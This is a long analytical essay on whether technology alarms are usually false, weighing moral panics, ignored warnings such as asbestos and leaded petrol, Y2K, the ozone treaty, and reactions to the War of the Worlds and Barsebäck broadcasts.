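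His best example is a 1995 *Time* cover story on internet pornography, which relied on a study by Martin Rimm, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University. Rimm reported that 83.5 percent of online images were pornographic. Other researchers discredited the study within weeks, but politicians had already quoted it in Congress, which soon passed a law against indecent material online. In another case, Illinois officials reported in 2011 that Russian hackers had broken into a water utility and disabled a pump. A congressman called the incident a wake-up call. Investigators then found that a contractor had logged in to check the system while travelling in Russia, and that the pump had failed for unrelated reasons.

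Thierer is less convincing on the fear that sexual predators would use MySpace, an early social network, to reach children. In 2006, 410 members of the House of Representatives voted to ban such sites from schools and libraries. Thierer argues that the fear had almost no basis, citing a 2002 federal study in which only 115 of an estimated 150,200 child abductions fitted the stereotype of a stranger carrying a child off. But the study came out before social networks were popular, so it can't show their effect. Abduction was also only one of parents' fears.

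Thierer thinks education and gradual adjustment usually work better than precautionary rules. He also suspects that panics now peak and fade faster because new technologies keep arriving. *Social media and moral panics* argues nearly the opposite, that social media make people more prone to panic. Thierer extended his account to AI in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (2024), written with Weiss-Blatt and Barkley.

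### Why experts might overrate other people's weakness

If so many alarms were exaggerated, the third-person effect may explain why intelligent people kept raising them. W. Phillips Davison of Columbia University named the effect in *The Third-Person Effect in Communication* (1983). He proposed that people expect the mass media to influence others more than themselves, and supported this with several small experiments. Monck, in *The Third Person Effect*, quotes one of Davison's illustrations, a 1945 poll of Americans about the mass killing of Jews in Europe. Nearly four out of five said the killings had not changed their own attitudes towards Jews in the United States, but more than half expected them to change other people's attitudes.

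Davison observed that hardly any censor admits to having been corrupted by the material he wants to ban. Thierer overstates the case when he treats the third-person effect as the main explanation for many people's wish to restrict news, rap lyrics and video games. A gap between what people say about themselves and about others doesn't show which judgement is wrong, and Davison himself wondered whether people underestimate the effects on themselves. Adults may well be right to think that they are harder to influence than a 12-year-old.

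The third-person effect also describes people in general. Like the disaster myths that emergency workers share with the public, it gives no reason to think that experts are especially prone to error. Age may matter more than expertise. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* reports that people with personal experience of a technology are less likely to believe that it corrupts the young, and Thierer quotes the psychologist Christopher Ferguson's observation that most critics of video games are over 35 and often admit that they have never played. But familiarity can also lead people to underestimate a danger, as with the generations who grew up around cigarettes.

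Another explanation is that alarm brings money and attention. Orben notes that research on a feared technology promises funding and prestige, which researchers may lose if they find nothing to fear. Thierer describes an American charity for missing children that repeatedly valued the online trade in child pornography at $20 billion a year but could not produce evidence for the figure. *Psychology needs to get tired of winning* criticises psychologists who announced a mass mental health crisis during Covid-19 and recommended preventive programmes for large parts of the population, although research shows that most people are resilient even under severe stress.

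A critic could make the same interest claim against companies that gain from delaying regulation, and against think tanks that oppose regulation on principle.

### A century of predicted doom

The fears described so far mostly concern children's morals, nerves and manners, but Mueller lists predictions that civilisation would end. After the First World War, a British prime minister warned that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. Soon after the Second, H. G. Wells wrote that the end of "everything we call life" was close and inescapable. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau declared that the world was moving towards a strategic nuclear war and that nothing could be done to prevent it. Mueller points out that the Cold War instead ended with scarcely a shot fired.

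The list counts heavily against people who were certain that nuclear war would come, as Morgenthau was, but much less against people who thought it was possible. If the chance of a nuclear war had been 10 percent in every decade from 1950 to 2020, the chance of avoiding one for all seven decades would have been 0.9 to the seventh power, or about 48 percent. People who warned of that risk would have been right about the danger and still have had almost an even chance of looking foolish in 2020.

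Mueller complains that today's alarmists protect themselves by giving probabilities, because someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent can claim afterwards to have been 90 percent right. He has a point, since one quiet decade can hardly refute such a forecast, though it can hardly vindicate a sceptic either. He also quotes with approval a *New York Times* editorial's claim that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. But people seldom decide to restrain something that nobody has warned them about, so some of the failed prophets may have helped prevent the disasters they predicted.

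There is disagreement about when this kind of fear began. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, from 2026, argues that there was no popular fear of technological apocalypse before the First World War, even during the Industrial Revolution. Victorian intellectuals worried that coal would run out and end industrial civilisation, but this "coal question" made almost no impression on the public. After 1918 nearly every thinker and pundit in the West suddenly feared that ever more powerful weapons would destroy civilisation. The fear became a political force, and Palladium credits it with the League of Nations and the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warship building.

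Mueller suggested something similar in 1991, in a passage that Roads to the Great War's *Was World War I Experienced as a Premonition of Apocalypse?* (2022) reprints without endorsing. In *The End of the World as We Know It* (1997), Wojcik places the turn to pessimism after the Second World War. He writes that earlier visions of the world's destruction had usually been hopeful, because they treated it as the beginning of a better society. Wojcik is writing about American beliefs, many of them religious, so both dates could be right. Palladium's sharp break is harder to defend, because Wells had published *The War in the Air*, a novel in which aerial bombing brings down civilisation, in 1908.

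Palladium's dating, even if only roughly right, weakens the idea that all these alarms express one permanent habit of mind. Complaints that new media spoil the young are ancient and have been made about almost every medium. Fear of technological apocalypse seems to have spread after a war in which machine guns and industrial supply killed people on a scale nobody living had seen. Palladium says that people of the time were right to expect more destructive weapons but wrong to conclude that these would eventually destroy civilisation. So far, the weapons have not done so. The fact that dime novels were harmless is not evidence about whether the fear of weapons was mistaken.

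### Social media and adolescents

All these examples can be judged with hindsight. The argument over social media shows what it is like to make the same judgement before anyone knows the outcome.

The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt made the best-known case for alarm in his book *The Anxious Generation* (2024). Depression and anxiety among adolescents rose sharply in the United States and several other countries from the early 2010s, when smartphones and social media became a normal part of growing up. Haidt argues that these technologies largely caused the rise, because they led children to sleep less, see less of their friends, find it harder to concentrate and in some cases become addicted. He also thinks parents cannot solve the problem one child at a time, because a girl whose friends are all on Instagram is lonely if she stays off it. He wants children to stay off social media until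 they are 16.

The psychologist Candice Odgers wrote in her *Nature* review of the book that the science did not support his main claim. She accepts that many adolescents are in trouble, but argues that most studies have found small associations or none between social media and mental health. Where there is an association, she says, unhappy adolescents may be turning to social media rather than being made unhappy by it.

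The best-known number in the dispute comes from a 2019 study by Orben and Andrew Przybylski, who used surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4 percent of the variation in their well-being. The figure measures how closely differences in well-being between adolescents track differences in their technology use. The online magazine Future repeats a popular summary of Orben's results that says technology tilts adolescents "less than half a percent" away from feeling well, about as much as eating potatoes does, which wrongly suggests that each child became half a percent less happy.

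If technology use accounts for 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being, the correlation between them is the square root of 0.004, or about 0.06. In a school of 1,000 pupils, about 250 of the 500 heaviest device users would be in the unhappier half of the school if use and well-being were unrelated. With a correlation of 0.06 and scores that follow a bell curve, about 260 would be, compared with 240 of the 500 lightest users, a difference that would be hard to notice in a playground.

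That counts against any claim that screen time explains most of the unhappiness in the school. It doesn't settle whether Haidt is right, because the average may hide a few pupils who are badly harmed by social media among many who are unaffected or helped. "Digital technology" also covers much more than social media, and Haidt and his allies object that this makes the harm look smaller. Orben partly supports them in her own 2020 article, where she advises researchers to study particular uses and groups of people rather than a technology as a whole.

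Haidt's trap also makes the harm harder to measure. If a whole school has moved its social life online, pupils who rarely use their phones lose out too, so a comparison of heavy and light users will miss the loss. Researchers have to compare whole schools, countries or periods instead, and these differ in many other ways. Haidt's argument is therefore strongest where the evidence is hardest to interpret, which weakens his case but does not disprove it.

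In 2020 Orben listed the claim that smartphones cause depression alongside earlier claims about radio and comics. But five years later, according to the University of Cambridge, she and J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University argued in *Science* that technology companies release products to millions of people before completing basic safety tests, leave the safety research to poorly funded outsiders, withhold the data, and then cite the lack of proof as a reason not to regulate. Matias compared this with what oil and chemical companies have done. The two researchers proposed public registers of harm and a lower standard of proof for starting to test remedies, which they called "minimum viable evidence". The standard would drop further if a company obstructed research.

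Since December 2025, Australian law has required major social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. Companies can be fined up to 49.5 million Australian dollars, but children and parents face no penalty. The law addresses Haidt's trap, because a child who is kept off a platform will have friends who are kept off it too. By the logic of the Tech Panic Cycle, politicians pass this kind of law at the height of hysteria.

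The Australian law may not show who is right. It applied to the whole country at once, so researchers have no unaffected group of Australian children for comparison, and some children will get round it. If adolescents' mental health improves, researchers will have to check whether it also improved in countries without such a law. If it stays the same, Haidt's supporters can say that enforcement was weak or that the harm takes years to undo. Researchers would have learned more from a phased introduction, with some states starting a year or two before others.

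A checklist of the signs of panic would not have helped the Australian government decide, because worried parents, ambitious politicians, dramatic headlines and a threat to the young would all be present even if Haidt were entirely right. Odgers and Haidt disagree about things that evidence could in principle settle, such as whether the unhappiness or the heavy use comes first, and whether adolescents recover when a whole group of friends gives up social media. The platforms hold much of the data that researchers would need to answer these questions, so even a government that thinks Haidt is exaggerating has good reason to make them share it.

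## The case that sound warnings are usually ignored

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* consists mostly of cases in which somebody pointed out a danger years or decades before governments acted, whereas writers who distrust new alarms collect warnings that came to nothing. The agency, which advises the European Union, published the first volume in 2001, with 14 case studies ranging from overfishing to mad cow disease. A second volume followed in 2013 and, according to its *Introduction*, added long-known problems such as leaded petrol and tobacco smoke, and newer ones such as the effect of insecticides on honeybees. The agency favours the precautionary principle, the idea that governments may act against a serious danger before the evidence is conclusive.

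### Asbestos and leaded petrol

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that does not burn, which made it popular for insulation and brake linings. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that its dust was injuring workers. In 1906 a French inspector described about 50 deaths at an asbestos mill in Normandy. By 1918 American insurers were generally refusing to cover asbestos workers. In 1930 a British government study found scarred lungs in about a quarter of the 363 workers it examined. Britain introduced dust controls the next year, but they covered only factories that made asbestos products, not the builders and shipyard workers who used them.

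Worse evidence followed in 1955, when the epidemiologist Richard Doll showed that long-serving workers at one asbestos factory had about ten times the usual risk of lung cancer. In 1960 doctors in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lung, and some of their patients had only lived near the mines. Britain banned the last common form of asbestos in 1999, 101 years after Deane's report. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, a news report on the agency's first volume, puts the deaths from mesothelioma in the hundreds of thousands.

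The 101-year figure is a little unfair to the early officials. Deane had seen sick workers and sharp dust, but she had no study showing how many people the dust harmed, and nobody yet suspected cancer. The government had its own study by 1930 and Doll's by 1955, so the 44-year delay after Doll is much harder to excuse. Mesothelioma also tends to appear decades after a person breathes the dust, so the deaths in any one year were a poor measure of the harm that year's exposure was doing.

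People had known for centuries that lead was a poison, so the makers of leaded petrol could not plead ignorance. In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer working for General Motors, discovered that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. Public health scientists objected the next year, but sales began in 1923. In October 1924 five workers at a New Jersey refinery died after hallucinations and convulsions, and newspapers began calling the product "loony gas".

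The US Surgeon General called a conference in May 1925, and the makers suspended sales of leaded petrol. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that the poisoning would come on so gradually that leaded petrol would be in almost universal use before the public noticed. A committee of experts then studied the question for about seven months. It examined some 250 men, including drivers and garage workers, found no good grounds for a ban and asked for further research. Sales resumed in 1926, and for the next four decades the companies that profited from lead paid for most of the research.

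In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson estimated that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead. The United States began to reduce lead in petrol in the 1970s, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed to meet smog rules. It banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021.

Leaded gasoline alarmed the public in 1924, after refinery workers died suddenly and gruesomely, and several cities and states banned it. The 1925 committee looked for the kind of poisoning that had killed the workers, and it studied grown men over a few months, so it was very unlikely to find slow damage to children's brains. Public fear rose and then faded as motorists got used to the product, which is the pattern the cycle models would predict for a harmless one.

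### Why people wait

Playing down a warning, as people with normalcy bias do, is often reasonable. Someone who has heard 50 fire alarms at work, all of them drills or faults, has good evidence that the next one won't be a real fire either. So people check a warning before acting on it, which researchers call milling. The sociologist Thomas Drabek found that most people advised to leave before a disaster consult four or more sources before they decide, and at least 70 percent of survivors of the September 11 attacks talked to someone before leaving. Milling does little harm when a hurricane is two days away, but the crowd in the Station nightclub fire had no time for it.

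Checking with others also goes wrong when the others are checking too. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley tested this by asking people to fill in a questionnaire in a small room. As a textbook from CNM, a college in New Mexico, describes it, white smoke began to come through a vent after a few minutes and thickened until it filled the room, while the experimenters watched through a one-way mirror. There were three conditions:

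- Among people who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke within four minutes.
- Among people who sat with two actors, only 10 percent reported it. The actors shrugged at the smoke and went back to their questionnaires, according to Academy 4SC's *The Smoky Room Experiment*.
- Among groups of three real participants, somebody reported it in three groups out of eight, or 38 percent.

The last figure understates how much being in a group discouraged people from reporting the smoke, because a group was counted if even one member reported it. If each of the three had independently been as likely to report it as a person alone, the chance of all three staying silent would have been 0.25 cubed, or under 2 percent, and about 98 percent of groups would have raised the alarm. People in groups also took longer to notice the smoke, over 20 seconds on average compared with about 5 for people alone.

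Those who stayed in their seats said afterwards that they had taken the smoke for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and a couple suspected a gas meant to make them answer truthfully. They stayed because they had concluded that there was probably no fire, not because they were brave. Each had reached that conclusion by looking round at the calm faces of others who were doing the same thing.

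The smoke experiment was small, with only eight groups and ten people placed with actors, and participants who knew a researcher was next door may have assumed that someone was dealing with the problem. Later work has also qualified the broader claim that crowds discourage people from helping. *Bystander Effect* (2019) reports a study of closed-circuit television footage from several countries, which found that large numbers of bystanders may be much more helpful than psychologists had thought. But a fight is easy to recognize, and people are safer stepping in as a group. Smoke from a vent is ambiguous, and being in a group does not make it less dangerous.

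The experiment complicates the reassuring findings of disaster research. Staying calm stops people from trampling one another, but it also leads those around them to think that nothing is wrong. An official who goes on television to tell everybody to stay calm reinforces that impression.

None of this explains why warnings about asbestos were ignored for a century, since factory inspectors had plenty of time to check whether the danger was real. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* blames businesses that would bear the short-term costs of acting, and scientists who insist on very strong evidence of causation. Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* draws on work by Ozonoff and Boden to add reasons from inside government. An agency that admits to a problem will be expected to solve it, and may be asked why it did not act before. It also knows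 that the industry concerned may accuse it of creating hysteria, and fear of that accusation can keep officials quiet even when they do not fear the public.

### When people heed a warning

When the European Environment Agency prepared its first volume, it also looked for false alarms. edie reports that the agency found none strong enough to include, but named the millennium bug, or Y2K, as a possibility for later study. Y2K is a good candidate for a false alarm and also the standard example of the prevention paradox.

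Programmers had long stored years as two digits to save memory. A program that worked out the age of someone born in 1940 subtracted 40 from 99 in 1999 and got 59. In 2000 it would subtract 40 from 0 and get minus 40. Programmers could widen the year to four digits, or make the program treat 00 to 29, for example, as 2000 to 2029. Neither repair was difficult, but programmers had to find every place that needed it. The US Social Security Administration started in 1989 and had more than 30 million lines of code to check. Banks, airlines and power companies also checked their code, and estimates of the worldwide cost start at about $300 billion.

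Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, but one exception shows that the fault was real. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The mistake went unnoticed for months.

The best evidence against the alarm is that countries that prepared late or spent little, such as Italy and Russia, came through about as well as the United States. The US State Department had expected enough trouble to let non-essential embassy staff leave Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Moldova before the new year. The comparison is not quite fair, because the less prepared countries depended less on computers, often used foreign software that its makers had already repaired, and could copy methods that others had paid to develop. Even so, if unrepaired systems had been as dangerous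 as the gloomiest forecasters said, some should have failed badly. The repairs probably saved many businesses from expensive nuisances, but the predictions of social collapse were wrong.

Officials, meanwhile, had begun to worry about the public. In 1999 John Koskinen, who coordinated the American government's preparations, said that overreaction was becoming one of the biggest remaining problems. The Federal Reserve, also worried about withdrawals, arranged for an extra $50 billion in banknotes. No run on the banks followed. As with the computers, this may mean that the danger was overstated or that the preparations worked. Officials may have underrated the public again, or depositors may have felt less need to hurry because they knew the banks had plenty of cash.

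The ozone treaty is an easier case, because scientists understood in some detail what would have happened without it. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, and Midgley, who developed leaded petrol, had helped to develop them too. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it in a second reaction, and can then react with another ozone molecule. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone, which screens out the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

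Manufacturers disputed the theory. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but world production continued. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. Two years later governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, which they later tightened into an almost complete phase-out. Slides by CHE (2013), an environmental health group, cite a United Nations estimate that action since 1987 prevents 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cases of cataract. NASA scientists found in a simulation that without the treaty about two-thirds of the world's ozone would have been gone by 2065.

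Those numbers describe a world that never existed, and a sceptic may reasonably distrust the exact figures. But researchers could measure the chlorine, the ozone and the hole, whereas nobody can rerun January 2000 with the old software in every bank. People can check a successful warning if those who gave it explained how the harm would happen and left something to measure.

### Asilomar and the Cambridge board

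The early history of genetic engineering shows that warnings sometimes come from experts and that other experts sometimes heed them. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from one organism to DNA from another, making recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he postponed the experiment.

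In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to stop certain experiments until they knew more. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments, but ruled out the most dangerous ones for the time being. The precautions for riskier experiments included using bacteria so weakened that they could hardly live outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in June 1976.

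The claim that people raise alarms out of self-interest fits this episode badly, since those who raised the alarm were delaying their own research. It fits what happened next a little better. By acting first, scientists largely kept control of the rules, and their meeting did not take up biological weapons or the ethics of altering human beings.

The public then became involved in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard University wanted to build a laboratory for moderately risky experiments. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had feuded with Harvard for years, warned of incurable diseases and even monsters. In the summer of 1976, the city council asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to suspend such work while a board of residents looked into it.

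None of the members worked with recombinant DNA. The chairman ran a heating-oil business, and the others included a doctor, a structural engineer and a former city councillor. They met for about four months and questioned scientists on both sides. In January 1977 they unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the national guidelines with further safeguards, such as a city committee to oversee it and checks on the strains of bacteria in use. The council turned the recommendations into law in February. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

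One board in a university town, whose members had months to spend, can't represent the public in general. It does show that people without special training can reach a measured decision after hearing frightening testimony from quarrelling experts, even when the most excitable person involved is an elected official.

It is harder to say whether Asilomar was a false alarm. The feared epidemics never came, and starting in 1978, authorities relaxed the guidelines as evidence of safety built up. James Watson came to regret signing the 1974 letter. But the scientists had said, correctly, that they did not know how large the danger was. Some laboratories lost a year or two of work to the pause, a modest delay in exchange for finding out.

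### How many alarms were false?

The agency's second volume finally dealt with false alarms. Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts, and found 88 cases in which someone had claimed that governments overreacted. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence", that the risk did not exist. They borrowed that phrase from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where it means a confidence of at least 67 percent. Only four of the 88 cases met both conditions.

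| Verdict | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain; damage to the ozone layer; second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| The jury is still out | 32 | Mobile phones; genetically modified organisms |
| Nobody regulated | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism; coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power; hair dyes and cancer |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
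| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976; saccharin; food irradiation; corn blight |

The swine flu case shows how a real false alarm can look to the people who must decide what to do. In January 1976 twelve soldiers fell ill at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one died after a forced march. The virus resembled the strain of 1918, and the theories of the time suggested that an epidemic was due. One member of the vaccine advisory committee proposed making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but the committee hardly discussed this. President Ford said "you ought to gamble on the side of caution", and the government set out to vaccinate everybody. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million people had received the vaccine by the time reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, led officials to stop the programme. By mid-December they knew of 107 cases of the syndrome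 and six deaths.

Hansen and Tickner think the decision was defensible given what people knew at the time. They may be right, but the man who wanted to store the vaccine had the same information.

Coverage of their review overstated its findings. PreventionWeb said that a precautionary approach is "nearly always beneficial", and BusinessGreen's *Evidence backs greater role for environmental 'precautionary principle'* said that scientists' early alarms about new technologies are "rarely false". The review started from accusations of overreaction, many of them from a handful of books hostile to regulation, and found that most did not meet its test. This counts against the accusers, but it does not show how often warnings in general are right.

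The test leaves out some alarms that were plainly wrong. Large studies have found no link between autism and the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella, but the test does not count the scare as a false alarm because no regulator restricted the vaccine. An article from Cambridge Network, a business group in England, complains about the review's categories. It wrongly says that the review left MMR among the undecided cases, but the complaint is partly fair. Hansen and Tickner were asking whether governments overreacted, while a frightened parent wants to know whether the warning was true.

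Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, makes a more serious criticism of the original version of the review, a journal article by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007). He argues that they called risks "real" on weak grounds. He says they treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements, and took the assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the danger from dioxin was real. By such criteria, he argues, even a nonexistent risk can pass for a real one. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort some cases differently, but stand by their main finding.

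The share of false alarms depends heavily on how the cases are sorted. Four false alarms in 88 is under 5 percent. If we leave out the 43 cases that were undecided or that nobody regulated, it is four in 45, or about 9 percent. If all 43 turned out to be false alarms, the total would be 47 in 88, or 53 percent. That is certainly too high, because the unregulated cases include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that caused serious infections. But finding the right figure requires deciding how to classify those 43 cases, which make up about half the list.

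The sociologist Allan Mazur found a different rate of false alarms in a list of 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971, which an earlier researcher had compiled. He judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 (42 percent) false, according to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book in *Resources*. The two lists overlap, and their judges disagree about the 1959 scare over weedkiller on cranberries. The review calls it false, while Hansen and Tickner leave it undecided.

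Mazur also looked for signs that could have helped people tell true warnings from false ones at the time. Warnings were more often true when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution rather than from officials or campaigners, and when they did not arrive amid other health scares. Heavily publicised warnings were no more or less likely to be true. Rachel Carson's warning about the pesticide DDT was sound but had neither sign, since she was writing as a journalist and her book followed several other scares. So Mazur's signs are more useful for deciding which warnings to check first than for deciding which to dismiss.

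Both lists also select cases by how they turned out, so neither shows how often warnings are right. Suppose a newspaper prints 100 health warnings in ten years, of which 20 are true, and governments ignore half of the true ones. A historian of neglected warnings would find ten cases and conclude that warnings are right, while a historian of panics would find 80 and conclude that they are wrong, even though both judged every case correctly. The agency's first volume is the first kind of history, and the collections of funny stories about bicycles are the second. The rate is even harder to work out for warnings of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record a true one.

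Meynen (2013), writing from an environmental perspective in *Late lessons from early warnings*, calls the report a must-read but objects that the agency studies each hazard in a separate chapter. This structure does make it easy to see each delay as isolated bad luck.

Even a reliable rate would not settle what to do. If a precaution costs £1 million and would prevent a loss of £50 million, it is worth taking whenever the warning has a better than one in 50 chance of being right. A government following this rule could be wrong 19 times in 20 and still come out ahead. Hansen and Tickner argue that false alarms usually cost less than missed ones, and that people discover them sooner. Their argument depends on counting the full expense and harm of precautions, which can include deaths, as in 1976. The largest loss may have come from limiting nuclear power. Critics say that fear of accidents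 left the United States dependent on coal and other fossil fuels, while Hansen and Tickner reply that high costs had stopped most orders for new plants anyway. If the critics are even partly right, one misjudged fear could do more harm than many minor false alarms combined.

### Lee Clarke's worst cases

Lee Clarke argues in *Worst Cases* (2006) that societies think too little about catastrophe, although his work as co-author of "elite panic" might suggest that he wants less alarm. Officials and engineers usually ask how likely a disaster is, and they tend to stop there if the answer is "very unlikely". Clarke wants them to ask also what would happen if it came, a habit he calls possibilistic thinking. Someone who thinks a reactor is unlikely to fail may decide that the evacuation plan hardly matters, but asking what would happen if it did fail leads to practical questions, such as whether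 the evacuation buses have drivers.

He had shown in an earlier book, *Mission Improbable*, how organisations avoid that second question. They write what he calls fantasy documents, which are plans for disasters so large that nobody really knows how to handle them. The plans reassure people mainly by existing. The oil industry had such plans for Alaska before the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground there in 1989, but they were of little use against the spill.

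Clarke's two arguments fit together. Officials often say they can't discuss the worst case because people would panic. If people seldom panic, that excuse fails, and residents near a chemical plant can help find gaps in the plan.

Clarke's advice is harder to follow when money is short, because almost anything has a worst case. The officials of 1976 were thinking possibilistically when twelve sick soldiers made them fear a repeat of the 1918 flu pandemic. Clarke sensibly says that possibilistic thinking should supplement the study of probabilities, not replace it. But this gives a health minister facing a new virus no rule for choosing when the two approaches lead to different decisions.

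## How people reacted to broadcast reports of catastrophe

Officials who withhold bad news usually assume that the news alone could make people lose control. It would be unethical to test this by telling a city that it was about to be destroyed, but radio stations in the United States, Sweden and Ecuador and the state government of Hawaii have come close by reporting imaginary catastrophes. In all four cases, people were reacting to the report, not to an actual disaster.

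### The War of the Worlds, 1938

On 30 October 1938 the American network CBS broadcast a play by Orson Welles's company, the Mercury Theatre, based on H. G. Wells's novel about an invasion from Mars. It began as dance music repeatedly interrupted by news bulletins. Actors playing astronomers, army officers and a cabinet secretary described Martians landing in New Jersey and devastating the state. CBS announced four times that the play was fiction. But the Munich crisis had recently accustomed listeners to real bulletins of this kind, as Potter (2003) points out in *“Jitterbugs” and “Crack-pots”*.

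Most estimates of how many people believed the play go back to Hadley Cantril, a Princeton psychologist who published *The Invasion from Mars* in 1940. According to Time's *Radio*, his team estimated that 6 million people heard the broadcast, 1.7 million (about 28 percent) took it for news and 1.2 million (20 percent) were frightened. But Quarantelli wrote that, on Cantril's own data, only 12 percent of the audience even remotely believed it.

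Quarantelli does not explain his figure of 12 percent, which is less than half of Cantril's 28 percent. He may have confused the share of the public that heard the broadcast with the share of listeners who believed it, since Cantril drew on a Gallup poll in which about 12 percent of adults said they had heard it. He may instead have divided 1.2 million frightened people by an audience of 10 million, which also gives 12 percent and fits Potter's audience estimate of 9 to 12 million. Either way, 28 percent is the better summary of what Cantril reported.

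Cantril's estimate of the audience may be much too high. The Library of Congress (2016) describes a telephone survey of 5,000 households that evening, in which only about 2 percent had tuned in to the play. The ventriloquist Edgar Bergen was on a rival network at the time. About 27 million American households had a radio, so 2 percent would be 540,000 homes, or about 1.6 million people if three were listening in each. Cantril thought more people than that had believed the play.

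The telephone survey missed everyone without a telephone, and its estimate is based on about 100 listening households. It may also have missed people who tuned in late. Potter reports that 40 to 50 percent of listeners in CBS and Gallup surveys said they had done so, many of them after Bergen's first act. But even if half the audience tuned in late and the survey missed all of them, the total would only double, to about 3 million. Gallup questioned people weeks later, when the broadcast was famous and some may have wanted to say they had heard it.

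Many frightened listeners looked out of the window, tried another station or looked up the programme in the newspaper. Herta Herzog, who conducted the early in-depth interviews, called this "checking up" (Pooley and Socolow, 2013, *Checking Up on The Invasion from Mars*). Others telephoned newspapers and the police. The *New York Times* counted 875 calls, and New York's police headquarters reportedly received more than 2,000 in 15 minutes. The city manager of Trenton, New Jersey, complained that his police could not use their communications for about three hours. Calling the police to ask whether the state was under attack was sensible, but so many people did it that anyone in Trenton who needed an ambulance that evening might have had trouble getting one.

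There is much less evidence that people fled. Quarantelli found that the stories of flight in Cantril's book came from newspapers, with almost no acknowledgment, and readers could easily mistake them for survey results. Cantril's team interviewed 135 people, but already knew that 100 of them had been upset. Such interviews can help explain why people were frightened, but can't be used to estimate how many were.

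Newspapers reported that the *War of the Worlds* broadcast caused panic. BBC's *The Halloween myth of the War of the Worlds panic* quotes the *New York Times* headline "Radio Listeners in Panic, Taking War Drama as Fact". In Big Think's *Halloween’s Media Myth*, the media historian W. Joseph Campbell explains that he read the coverage and found it largely anecdotal. Pooley and Socolow argued in *Slate* that newspapers exaggerated the panic because radio threatened their business, and Poynter quotes their conclusion that it was "so tiny as to be practically immeasurable".

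Rivalry with radio may have influenced the headlines, but newspapers may also have made an honest mistake. A reporter on duty that night heard from hundreds of frightened callers and from nobody who was enjoying the play at home. The Arizona Daily Star's *Hysteria Sweeps Nation When Radio Reports Mythical War* describes a man who had put his children in the car, filled the tank and then telephoned to ask where it was safe. The story may well be true, but newspapers were wrong to treat such callers as representative of the country. The letters that arrived later gave the opposite impression. Of the 1,770 people who wrote to CBS's main station, 1,086 were complimentary.

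The researchers also had a stake in the results. Pooley and Socolow show that the Princeton radio project was in financial trouble and needed a success before its grant came up for renewal. Its staff called the new work the "Mass Hysteria Study". CBS had good reason to hope that few people had been frightened. Frank Stanton, a CBS researcher, wrote a questionnaire that same night because he expected critics to accuse the network of stirring up the population. CBS never published the results, though Cantril used them.

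The calls alone show that thousands of people were worried enough to do something, so *Slate*'s account goes too far if it leaves readers thinking that nothing happened. The available evidence suggests that most of these people wanted to find out whether the news was true, and that few fled.

### Barsebäck, 1973

On 13 November 1973 a youth programme on Swedish radio broadcast an invented news report about the nuclear power station at Barsebäck, on the coast facing Copenhagen. In the report, a cooling pipe had burst, the emergency cooling had failed and the core had melted. Radioactive gas was drifting towards Denmark, where people were fleeing in panic to shelters. An actor playing the former prime minister Tage Erlander said that things would probably work out. Bennesved explains in *Efterkrigstidens samhällskontakter* that the story was set in 1984 and was meant to introduce a debate about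 nuclear power. The real power station had not yet started up and had no radioactive material on site.

More than a million people had their radios tuned to the channel. A Swedish government board responsible for psychological defence asked researchers at Lund University, led by the sociologist Karl Erik Rosengren, to study how they had reacted. According to Quarantelli's summary of the survey, fewer than 10 percent of the audience believed the report at all, fewer than 1 percent acted on it, and nobody fled. One woman told the researchers that she had thought war had broken out and everyone would die. She was about to go and look for her husband when he came home safely on his tractor.

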